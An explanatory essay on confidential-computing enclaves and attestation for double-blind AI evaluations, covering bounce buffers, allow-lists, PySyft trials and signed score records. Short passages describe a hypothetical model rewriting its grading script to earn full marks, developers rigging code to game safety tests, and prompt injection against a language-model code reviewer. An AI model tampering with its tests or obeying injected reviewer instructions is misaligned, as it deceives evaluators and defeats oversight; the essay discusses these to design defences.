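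Larger models need more than one such server or a newer design. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. A model of several terabytes would then fit inside one protected system. Nobody outside Nvidia appears to have examined it as closely as Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

Nvidia also plans to replace the bounce buffer with encryption built into the PCIe link, which would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. This should be faster and would give programmers fewer chances to forget to encrypt something. According to Gu and colleagues, a recent version of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

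### Checking the enclave from a distance

These protections don't help the developer if the host can lie about having an enclave. The developer sees only messages from a machine that somebody else controls, so it uses attestation to find out what is sending them. Each part of the attestation procedure defeats a different trick by a dishonest host.

The host could write a program that imitates an enclave and keeps everything it receives. To prevent this, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive private keys for signing. An imitation doesn't have these numbers, so it can't produce a valid signature.

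A host could sign a fake attestation report with a key it made itself, so the developer follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the manufacturer. With TDX, Intel certifies a key belonging to the machine, and that key certifies the key that the Quoting Enclave, a small enclave written by Intel, uses to sign the report. The developer also looks for revoked keys and checks the version of the machine's security software, in case the host is using a genuine machine with a known flaw.

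A genuine enclave can still run software that copies the weights out, so the report includes measurements of the software. As the host loads the first pages of a TDX virtual machine, the TDX Module hashes them into a register, which it then locks. These pages contain the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Each program from then on measures the next one before starting it: the firmware measures the operating system's kernel, for example. The results go into four further registers, which software can update only by this formula:

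new value = SHA384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

SHA384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and the firmware loads a kernel with hash A and then boot settings with hash B, the register will hold SHA384(SHA384(0 ‖ A) ‖ B). A modified kernel would produce a different value. It couldn't restore the expected value, because the firmware records the kernel's hash before running it and no later program can set the register back.

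The host might save a report from an enclave running the expected software and present it again after switching to other software. To prevent this, the developer sends a *nonce*, a random number used only once, which the enclave includes in its report. The developer can then reject an old report because it has the wrong nonce.

The last trick is a relay, in which the host runs an ordinary machine, passes the developer's nonce to a genuine enclave elsewhere, and returns that enclave's report as its own. Everything in the report is correct, but the weights would go to the ordinary machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a report describes an environment, and that something must also link this environment to whoever receives the data. The enclave provides that link by generating a new key pair when it starts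 and putting a hash of the public key in the report. TDX reserves 64 bytes for such data, enough for a single hash of the nonce and the public key together. The developer then encrypts the weights so that the host can pass them along but only the holder of the matching private key can read them.

The verifier must check the GPU separately, because if the GPU's confidential mode were off, the host could read the weights from GPU memory even with a genuine enclave on the CPU. The H100 also has a secret key fused into the chip, and a chain of five certificates from Nvidia authenticates the key that signs the GPU's report. The report can hold up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values published by Nvidia.

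Software inside the confidential virtual machine can join the two attestations by checking the GPU. The CPU's report contains a measurement of that software, so a developer who accepts the report can also rely on the software's check of the GPU. Alternatively, a single outside service can check both reports. In the system described in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), this service releases secrets only after checking the virtual machine, the GPU and the application. Nvidia runs a similar checking service, described in its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. It's convenient, but a developer who uses it has to trust Nvidia's checks as well as its chips.

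### Sending the weights

Schnabl and colleagues describe the transfer as a short protocol. Their simplified version leaves out protection against replayed messages, so the listing below adds a nonce, n. W stands for the weights.

```
1. Enclave:    (pk, sk) = KeyGen()
2. Developer:  send a new nonce n
3. Enclave:    report = Attest(Hash(n ‖ pk)); send report and pk
4. Developer:  check signature, certificates, measurements, n and pk
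5. Developer:  (k, c) = Encapsulate(pk)
6. Developer:  e = Encrypt(k, W); send c and e
7. Enclave:    k = Decapsulate(sk, c)
8. Enclave:    W = Decrypt(k, e)
```

In the first step, the enclave generates a public key, pk, and a secret key, sk, which never leaves its encrypted memory. The next three steps are the attestation. If any check fails, the developer stops, and the host has learned nothing about the model.

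*Encapsulate* uses the public key, pk, to produce a fresh random key, k, and an encrypted copy of it, c, that only the holder of sk can decrypt. The developer encrypts the weights with k rather than pk because encryption with a shared key is fast, while public-key methods are far too slow for 1.5 terabytes. The enclave uses sk to recover k from c and then decrypts the weights. The encryption also includes a check for tampering, so decryption fails if the host changes even one bit on the way.

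The host can record pk, the report, c and e, but it can't get k from them without sk, and it can't read the weights without k. It can still delay or discard the messages.

The protocol doesn't prove which model the enclave received, so a score can be tied to a particular model only if the enclave separately records what it loaded.

### An encrypted container with a separate key

A developer can also encrypt the container that holds the model and send only the key after attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes such a design, which the software company is exploring with the open-source project Tinfoil. The developer encrypts and signs the container image before publishing it. The enclave starts with just enough unencrypted software to attest itself and request the key. After the developer's key server approves the attestation report,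 it sends the key, and the enclave decrypts the image inside its protected memory.

With an enclave, the evaluator can own and administer the machine without ever holding a readable copy of the model, unlike NIST, which decrypts the encrypted face-recognition submissions it receives.

Cheng and colleagues describe the same idea for an encrypted disk. The program that requests the key runs early in the startup process, when the measurements cover everything from the TDX Module to the small temporary system that starts the main one. If the host has changed any of these components, the developer's server doesn't send the key and the disk stays locked.

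The encrypted image can't be read without the key, so the developer can leave the image in ordinary storage and guard only the short key. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it has to request the key again at the next start, and the developer can refuse. But if every evaluator receives the same image, one leaked key decrypts every copy. Encrypting the image with a different key for each evaluator would limit the damage to one copy.

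Red Hat describes this as work in development, not part of a supported product. Frontier developers are also interested in the approach for their own services. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model weight security as one of two main reasons for adopting it.

### Knowing what the measured software is

A measurement is only a hash. If an enclave reports the same hash two days in a row, the developer knows that the software hasn't changed but can't determine from the hash alone what the software does. The evaluator could publish harmless source code, load a different program that copies the weights to a disk, and present that program's hash as the correct one.

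The developer can rule this out by building the software from source and comparing hashes. With ordinary software, the hashes often differ because the built file contains incidental details, such as the time of the build. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. The developer can then read the source, rebuild it and calculate which measurements to expect. It could also rely on someone else's rebuild. Trask and colleagues note that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

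Their own evaluation of a Gemini model fell short of this standard. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the operating system it used, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. This hardly affected the safety of the weights, since Google owned both the model and the cloud, but the evaluators had to trust Google with their questions.

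Even perfect reproducibility wouldn't cover the whole *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a TDX machine with an Nvidia GPU, the main software layers are these:

| Layer | What attestation reports | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| CPU microcode (the processor's built-in instructions) and security firmware | Version numbers | The version only; the code is closed |
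| TDX Module | Hash and version | The public source, but it must trust Intel that the signed program matches |
| GPU firmware | Hashes, in the GPU's own report | That the hashes match Nvidia's list; the code is closed |
| Virtual firmware, kernel and boot settings | Hashes | All of it, if the builds are reproducible |
| Applications and libraries | Hashes, if the software below measures them | Whatever is open and reproducible; parts of CUDA are closed |

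Trask and colleagues consider the closed CPU layers an acceptable risk. The developer already trusts the chipmaker to sign the attestation, and the signing key depends on the version of the closed code, so the host can't pass off an old version as a newer one. The developer can reject versions that are too old. Every customer also gets the same code, so the host can't prepare a special version for one victim. These are good reasons not to fear the host, but the weights have no protection if the chipmaker makes a mistake or gives in to government pressure. A developer that can't accept this risk shouldn't send its weights to an enclave on someone else's premises.

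### What a valid report does not show

A valid report shows that a genuine enclave loaded certain software. If that software has a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory, the measurements will still match, because the developer's own build would have the same flaw. Reproducible builds let people look for such flaws, but someone still has to inspect the code. A complete operating system has millions of lines to inspect, which is a good reason to remove everything the evaluation doesn't need.

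The report also doesn't show where the machine is. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that the signature looks the same whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or somewhere an attacker can take the machine apart.

Finally, the measurements describe the software as it was loaded, and the software may change afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. An administrator could wait until the developer had accepted the report, then log in and alter the code. Schambach and colleagues describe the same problem with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Its administrators can open a command line with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware doesn't stop them because the request arrives through software that the enclave is running.

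One solution is to give the decryption keys only to the measured application and to disable the operating system's tools for copying a program's memory. This suits a cloud service that administrators need to maintain. An evaluation usually runs once and then shuts down, so it would be simpler to leave out remote access. The developer could confirm from the source code and the measurements that there is none.

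The mechanisms described here would not by themselves catch an advanced AI model tampering with its own test. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could, because the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, and TDX's registers change only when software adds a new measurement, so they would stay the same if a model altered a running program in memory. Catching the change would take additional software, out of the model's reach, that keeps checking the program while it runs.

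## Hiding the test questions and both sides' code as well

An enclave protects its users' data from the owner of the machine. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions to the same enclave, and neither may see what the other sent. Memory encryption doesn't protect the developer and evaluator from each other, because the program that combines the weights and questions has to read both unencrypted inside the enclave. Their secrecy depends on what that program does, and parts of the program are usually secret as well.

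### The millionaires' problem

The computer scientist Andrew Yao described a simple version of this situation in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal the amount. Trask and colleagues use the puzzle to explain double-blind evaluation. One of the millionaires starts an enclave that runs a short public program, such as this one:

```
a = receive_from(Alice)
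b = receive_from(Bob)
send_to_both("Alice" if a > b else "Bob")
erase_everything_and_shut_down()
```

Both millionaires read the program and check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it. Then each sends an encrypted balance. It doesn't matter if Bob started the enclave, because Alice has read every line that will handle her number. If Bob has $5 million and the result shows that Alice is richer, he learns that she has more than $5 million, but both accepted this when they agreed on the question.

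An evaluation would work the same way if the weights and the questions were the only secrets. The two sides would agree on a public program that loads the model, asks it the 10,000 questions, compares its answers with the key and reports the share that are correct. Any developer that has already published its inference code could use such a program.

Frontier developers usually keep their inference code secret. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape". They also cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who read the inference code could copy some of these improvements. The evaluator may want to hide its grading code too, because a developer that knew the exact grading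 rules could train its model to score well without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

Each side therefore has to let the other run code it can't read. A hidden line in the inference code could send every question to the developer, and one in the grading code could copy the weights into the results.

### Redacting code while limiting what it can do

Trask and colleagues note that a secret program is made of ordinary parts. Running a language model takes a long series of additions, multiplications and similar operations on tables of numbers. Most developers take these operations from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, and the trade secret is how they combine them. The developer can therefore hide the combination and let a checking program confirm that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed *allow-list*. Every function on the list must be unable to send data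 out of the enclave.

The following example is a much simplified language model. The developer uploads this code:

```
def hidden_block(x, layer):
    a = torch.matmul(x, layer["a"])
    b = torch.matmul(x, layer["b"])
    s = torch.softmax(torch.matmul(a, torch.t(b)), dim=-1)
    return torch.add(x, torch.matmul(s, x))

def next_word(words, weights):
    x = weights["embed"][words]
    for layer in weights["layers"]:
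        x = hidden_block(x, layer)
    return torch.argmax(torch.matmul(x[-1], weights["out"]))
```

The evaluator receives this version:

```
def hidden_block(x, layer):
    [REDACTED: 4 lines]
    [calls only torch.add, torch.matmul, torch.softmax, torch.t]

def next_word(words, weights):
    x = weights["embed"][words]
    for layer in weights["layers"]:
        x = hidden_block(x, layer)
    return torch.argmax(torch.matmul(x[-1], weights["out"]))
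```

The evaluator can see that the model turns each word into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and picks the highest-scoring next word. It can't see the code inside a layer, but it knows that this code uses only four functions: one adds tables of numbers, one multiplies them, one converts numbers into proportions that add up to 1, and one swaps a table's rows and columns. However the developer arranges them, these functions can only turn numbers into other numbers, so they can't open a network connection or write a file.

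If the developer added a hidden line that posted `words` to its own web address, the checker would find a function that isn't on the list and reject the code. The list has to name individual functions because a single library can contain both safe and unsafe ones. PyTorch, for instance, also includes `torch.save`, which writes data to a file that another program could send out. Python makes checking harder because a program can change which function a name refers to while it runs. A hidden line could make `torch.add` refer to `torch.save`, so the checker has to reject that kind of reassignment too.

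In the system Trask and colleagues describe, a library called syft-restrict checks the code. The enclave sends each side the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts call only functions on the list.

The evaluator can redact its grading code in the same way, but that code needs tighter limits because the evaluator usually receives the result. If the grading code could read the weights, even `torch.add` would be dangerous, because a hidden line could add zero to every weight and return the unchanged weights to the evaluator as the "score". Trask and colleagues therefore say that the evaluator's list may contain only functions that neither contact the network nor leak the developer's intellectual property. Giving the grading code only the model's answers and agreeing on the form of the result in advance would be safer still.

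An allow-list also can't stop a developer from rigging the test with hidden code, because it protects only against theft of the questions. Using only additions and multiplications, a developer could build a block that recognises typical safety questions and makes the model answer them more cautiously.

### From mock assets to a released result

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, handles the exchange. According to OpenMined, its basic pattern is to send code to where the data is and return only results the data's owner has approved. A double-blind evaluation extends this to two owners, who must both approve.

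In the running example, the developer and the evaluator first agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special powers. The enclave starts up with its operating system, drivers and PySyft. Each side then requests an attestation report and checks it.

Each side can then upload a *mock asset*, a fake with the same format as the real asset. The developer's mock might be a tiny model that accepts the same commands as the real one but has random weights. The evaluator might upload ten invented questions. Each side downloads the other's mock and uses it to write and test its own code, much as PhenoBench's outside developers use synthetic health records. Two parties that already use a standard interface can skip this step.

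Next, both sides upload their real code, with any redactions, and their secret assets. Each side reviews the other's redacted code, and PySyft runs nothing until both have approved. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they specified when they submitted the code. When the enclave shuts down, it loses the key to its memory, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

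PySyft plays the same role as the public program in the millionaires' example. The attestation report that the two sides check at the start covers PySyft and the software beneath it. The secret code arrives later, and both sides rely on PySyft to run only what they approved.

A flaw in PySyft could therefore expose both sides' secrets, and earlier versions had a serious one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, covers versions up to 0.9.5. Those versions did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, such as opening files or running system commands, and they ran approved code inside the server's own process without isolation. A reviewer who overlooked one malicious line would have given its author control of the server. Attestation would not have revealed the problem. The evaluation of Google's Gemini model used a 0.10 version, which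 the entry does not list as affected.

The flaw also shows how much depends on the reviewers. A competent programmer could read a small inference program, perhaps a few hundred lines long, in an afternoon. Commercial inference software is much larger and often uses dozens of outside packages. For code of that size, automatic checks such as syft-restrict protect better than human review, provided they can handle all of it.

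### A rehearsal with public material in 2024

OpenMined first tried the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Neither organisation risked exposing a secret, because the trial used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

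Each organisation set up a *Datasite*, a PySyft server that stores its owner's assets and controls access to them. The enclave ran separately, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. To connect the three, each organisation had to change its firewall to let in traffic from the others. Many security departments would be reluctant to do that, and OpenMined has since said it has worked on avoiding new holes in firewalls.

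A researcher looked at the mock assets, wrote the evaluation in Python and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use each asset, when the code could run and who would get the results. Staff at both organisations read and signed all of the code without seeing the other side's data. They could check a shared log of every action in the project. After both organisations approved the code, their assets were sent to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

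The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing the evaluation together, discussing it and approving it. The test used five questions and a model with no secrets, so 28 minutes is probably close to the minimum for a first joint evaluation. That time excludes any approvals the participants needed from their own organisations beforehand.

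The participants found the process too technical. Some wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them inspect the certificates behind it.

The researcher could see GPT-2's complete architecture, which would be unacceptable for a proprietary model. The team proposed *deferred execution*, in which the researcher writes instructions that refer to parts of the model by name and the enclave later carries them out on the real model. The researcher would never need the code that defines those parts. The 2026 system's allow-list addresses the same problem by hiding code and restricting what it can call.

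This trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and complete it. It offers little evidence about security, because there was nothing to steal and neither side had a reason to refuse the other's code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

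In March 2026, before anyone had reached that goal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop confidential evaluations with PySyft. The center wants to use the results in voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### The 2026 evaluations of a Gemini model

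On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had let two outside organisations test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. Google had released this small, inexpensive model the year before. The model was proprietary and the test prompts were confidential, so this time both sides had something to protect.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, carried out the first evaluation. It used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. No model had ever processed these prompts. They tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, and how it dealt with hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons had guarded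 the prompts closely. The companies that wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and most members of MLCommons' own working groups that defined the hazards had not seen them.

AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went into the enclave, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff grade them. Google supplied the weights and the inference code. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore in particular. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

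The table compares AVERI's evaluation with the 2024 trial.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 evaluation by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Reserved AILuminate prompts (confidential) |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processor protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| GPU | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes |
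| Services that verified the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's | Google's |
| Could outsiders read all the model's code? | Yes | No |
| Published measurements | Time taken | None |

The paper by Trask and colleagues reports that the organisations completed a double-blind evaluation, but it omits the scores, the number of prompts and the time the test took. Isaac and colleagues direct readers to this paper for the findings, but these concern the method and not the model's behaviour, so readers cannot learn from them how safe the model was.

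AVERI's staff graded the responses themselves, which made the task easier because the enclave didn't have to run secret grading code. In the general scheme, an evaluator submits redacted grading code and the developer approves it, but this part remains largely untested.

The model was also small enough to run on a machine with a single GPU. For larger models, Trask and colleagues name confidential clusters of many machines as the next goal.

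### Code that AVERI could not inspect

The allow-list did not cover all the software. Google's inference code uses proprietary functions as well as functions from public libraries, and Trask and colleagues write that replacing the proprietary ones would have been too large an engineering task for the project. AVERI therefore could not read all the code that would handle its prompts or confirm that the hidden parts were harmless. The team explained this to AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

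AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, but Google had written the code that AVERI couldn't inspect. If that code had copied the prompts to another Google server, neither the allow-list nor AVERI's review would have caught it. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation for an operating system that nobody else can rebuild exactly. Google Cloud notes that customers in heavily regulated industries may require attestation from a third party. Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the prompts, which goes further than the evidence AVERI could check for itself.

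The evaluation did offer better protection against accidental leaks. AVERI sent its prompts encrypted to a machine set up for this purpose, rather than through ordinary API servers whose logs might have kept them. To leak them, Google's code would have had to send them out of the enclave or write them somewhere that outlasted it, which is less likely to happen by mistake than ordinary logging. This is a real improvement on a no-logging contract for an evaluator mainly worried about accidental contamination, but a much smaller one for an evaluator that suspects the developer of cheating.

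A future evaluation could reduce the problem without making Google rewrite its software. NIST ran the TrojAI detectors in containers without network access, so it didn't need to read their code. An enclave could run secret inference code the same way. Open-source software in the enclave would start the hidden program in a sealed container, pass it the questions and collect its answers. Both sides could read that outer software and check its measurement. The hidden program could then use any functions, as long as it couldn't break out of the container.

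The Gemini server communicated through *Unix domain sockets*, which let programs on the same machine exchange data without a network connection. These sockets would suit such a design, although the paper doesn't describe a barrier that cut the server off from the network. Any barrier would need careful testing, because the server also needs access to the GPU, and Nvidia's software for connecting containers to GPUs has had flaws that let programs escape their containers.

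### Would attestation stop a model from changing its own test?

Trask and colleagues expect attestation to stop a model from altering its weights, its sandbox or its *harness* (the program that gives it the test and records its answers). But a change made after startup doesn't affect attestation's measurements.

Suppose a cybersecurity test gives the model a command line inside the enclave, and the model uses it to rewrite the grading script so that every answer earns full marks. A new attestation report would still show the measurements taken before the change unless some program had measured the script again.

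The order of the PySyft procedure makes such a change even harder to notice. The two sides check the attestation report before they upload their code and assets, so the report can't cover those files. PySyft could hash each file when it arrives and check the hash again before and after the test, but this feature would have to be added, and it would work only if the model couldn't alter PySyft.

The enclave also does not stop by itself when a hash is wrong. A verifier outside the enclave compares the hashes and decides whether to send its data. By the time the test runs, the verifier has already sent that data.

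This weakness did not affect the Gemini evaluations as far as the paper describes them, since the model received prompts and returned text. It would matter in tests where a model can write files and run commands. Putting the harness on a separate machine or in a separate enclave, where the model can't reach it, would be better than relying on attestation to detect a change.

### The same arrangement for medical models

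Hospitals have a similar problem to AVERI's. A company with a model for reading brain scans wants to keep it secret, and a hospital that wants to test the model can't hand over its patients' scans. MLCommons runs MedPerf, an open-source platform for such tests. According to MLCommons, in the platform's ordinary form the scans stay at each hospital and the finished model goes from one site to the next. Like the container arrangement, this protects the test data but gives every hospital a copy of the model.

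In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud introduced a version of MedPerf that runs in enclaves. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that it uses Google's Confidential Space with Intel processors and H100 GPUs, the same combination as in AVERI's evaluation. The enclave must prove it is running approved code before it receives any patient data. Neither the participants nor Google can then see the scans or the model's code.

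Researchers are already using the system to test models that outline brain tumours. These tumours are rare, so no single hospital has many scans, and results from one hospital can mislead. In the project's validation work, one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. This is a strong reason to involve more hospitals, but some hospitals and companies may take part only if they can keep their data and models secret.

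Medical evaluation is easier in one respect, because only the scans and the model need protection. According to MLCommons, a committee oversees each MedPerf benchmark from the reference software to the release of results, so the participants can agree on the scoring method in advance. This makes the situation more like the millionaires' problem.

MLCommons designed MedPerf so that no medical data would leave the hospital, but the enclave version sends encrypted scans to an enclave in Google's cloud. A hospital has to decide whether encryption satisfies its legal duties to patients. It could avoid the problem by running an enclave on its own premises, which would still protect the model from the hospital's administrators, but it would need to buy suitable hardware.

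### A language model as go-between

Allow-lists fail when the secret code is too unusual, as Google's was. The two sides could hire someone they both trust to read the code and report whether it is safe, but that person would then know the secrets. A language model inside an enclave could do the same job and would lose everything it had read when the enclave shut down.

The two sides would choose a model with public weights, so that each could test it beforehand. They would also agree on its exact instructions. For the inference code in the running example, these might be: "Could any part of this program send the questions, or anything derived from them, to anyone except the evaluator? Answer yes or no." The developer would upload its complete source code, and the model would read it. A simple program with fixed rules would check that the model's reply was a single "yes" or "no" and pass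 that to the evaluator. The reply could reveal at most one bit of information about the code, whatever went wrong inside the enclave. The enclave would also have to build the inference program from the source code that the model had read. Otherwise the developer could submit harmless code for review and run something else.

The go-between could also check the evaluator's questions for the developer. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, which is hard to give without showing it the questions. The go-between could read all 10,000 and report whether they stay within the agreed subject, such as chemistry. An allow-list can't do this because the answer depends on what the questions mean. This is probably the most useful role for a go-between, since it solves a part of the mutual privacy problem that redaction doesn't address.

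The main weakness is that a language model can make mistakes, and one side may try to cause them. The developer could use *prompt injection*, such as adding a comment to its code claiming that independent experts had already found the code safe, or hiding instructions to answer "no". Because the model's weights are public, the developer could test thousands of versions on an identical copy until one worked, and would then need only one attempt in the enclave.

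A model with secret weights would be harder to practise on, but at least one side would have to trust a model it couldn't examine. The verdict could also leak a secret if, for example, the model were set up to answer "yes" whenever the code uses a particular architecture, whether or not the code is safe. One remedy is to use five models from different suppliers and release only the majority verdict, so that at least three would have to fail or collude.

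If the model rejects harmless code, the developer should be able to add an explanation and ask for another review. But a dishonest developer could use the same procedure to keep adjusting its code until the model accepted it, so the enclave should log every attempt and let the evaluator see the log. One correction before approval would look normal, but forty rejected versions would be good grounds for ending the evaluation.

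Open-source software for such a go-between already exists, but it is a prototype, and nobody appears to have used it to evaluate a proprietary frontier model. A language model can assess a much wider range of code than an allow-list can, and it can answer questions about meaning, but its errors are harder to predict. An allow-list rejects every function it doesn't contain, so it blocks unfamiliar tricks by default, whereas a language model may accept them because they are unfamiliar. For code like Google's, it would make sense to seal the program off from the network first and use the language model as an additional check.

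## Tying a published score to a particular model

Suppose the evaluator in the running example reports only that the model answered 61.4% of 10,000 secret questions correctly. Readers can't repeat the test, because the weights and questions are secret. They also can't tell which version of the model was tested, or whether someone changed the score afterwards. An enclave can remove much of this doubt by signing a record of the score and exactly what it ran.

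### What the record must contain

A score depends on more than the model's weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a method for checking a model's outputs, specifies a run by its architecture, weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. One sampling setting, the *temperature*, controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely next one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds hidden prompts to the list. These are instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

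Small details of an evaluation can change its results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard template for the Llama-3.2 model inserts the current date into every prompt. When their test runs spanned two days, up to 37.6% of prompts produced differences that the researchers could have mistaken for a hardware effect. Grading code can also change a score. Schnabl and colleagues report that one set of answers scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when they excluded replies that their grading code couldn't parse.

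For the running example, the record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
weights          9f3a...c1
inference code   42d7...0e
settings         b80c...77
test set         e615...9a
grading code     07bb...d4
result           6,140 of 10,000 correct
nonce            5d21...f8
```

The enclave computes the five hashes itself, from the files it has loaded. It then hashes the whole record and puts that hash into its attestation report, in the space reserved for such data. A reader can check the record in three steps:

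1. Verify the report's signature, and compare the enclave's measurements with those of the published evaluation software.
2. Hash the record and compare the result with the hash in the report. If someone had changed 6,140 to 6,940, the two would differ.
3. Compare the hashes of the weights, inference code and settings with those of the model that customers use.

The measurements matter as much as the signature, because someone could run a program in a genuine enclave that writes a false hash into the record.

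Nobody outside the developer can recompute the hash of secret weights, but matching hashes in two records show that both concern the same model. Tying a score to the model customers use therefore requires a second trustworthy record, from the service they use. The test set is easier to check, because once the evaluator retires and publishes its questions, anyone can hash the file and confirm that these were the questions used. A settings file is short and predictable, so an outsider could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash. The enclave can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing.

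*ManaTEE*, by Sun and Choi, describes an open-source tool for making records that tie a score to a model. The tool began at TikTok in 2024 and now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. It runs a standard benchmarking program on a secret model inside an Intel or AMD enclave, then signs the result together with a nonce and hashes of the model and the evaluation script. Both sides agree on the script beforehand, so the tool suits public benchmarks better than secret ones. Sun and Choi don't list separate hashes for the test set or the settings, so the script would have to specify both exactly.

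### Three protocols and a public log

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to link a developer's original model to a test score, and that score to every answer a user later receives. Its three protocols each start with a new enclave and the usual attestation.

The *prepare* protocol makes a smaller copy of the model, which developers need only when the enclave is too small for the full model. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, which *quantises* them, storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The enclave hashes both versions, returns the small one to the developer in encrypted form and publishes an attestation containing the two hashes. Anyone can then confirm that the small model came from the large one.

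In the *audit* protocol, the developer sends the model to the enclave, and the auditor sends its test code and questions. The enclave runs the model and the test code in a sandbox so that neither can interfere with the software that makes the record. The enclave then releases a single overall result and an attestation for the model, the test and the result.

The *inference* protocol serves the model to users. The enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. When the developer loads a model, the enclave compares its hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ. Each user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply and a new attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

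Each attestation carries the chip's signature, which shows that it is genuine. The attestations go into a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. A typical log regularly publishes a short hash computed from all its entries so far. If the operator later edited or removed an entry, the log would no longer match that hash, and anyone who had kept the hash could prove the change.

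According to the text, the audit attestation covers the result, but the published pseudocode puts only the hashes of the model and the test into the attestation and publishes the result separately. An implementer should close this gap, because the host controls the network connection and could otherwise replace the score without invalidating the attestation.

### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. Their AWS Nitro enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they quantised the model to 4 bits and ran it on the CPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (attempts to get toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on two ordinary CPU machines and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU. Prices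 and speeds refer to *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

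With only 500 questions, chance has a noticeable effect on the accuracy figures. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.514 × 0.486/500) ≈ 0.022

The enclave's score of 51.4% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which easily exceeds the differences among the three CPU runs. The 7.5-point gap between the enclave and GPU scores has a margin of about 6 points if the two samples are treated as independent. With 10,000 questions, the margin on a single score would be about one point.

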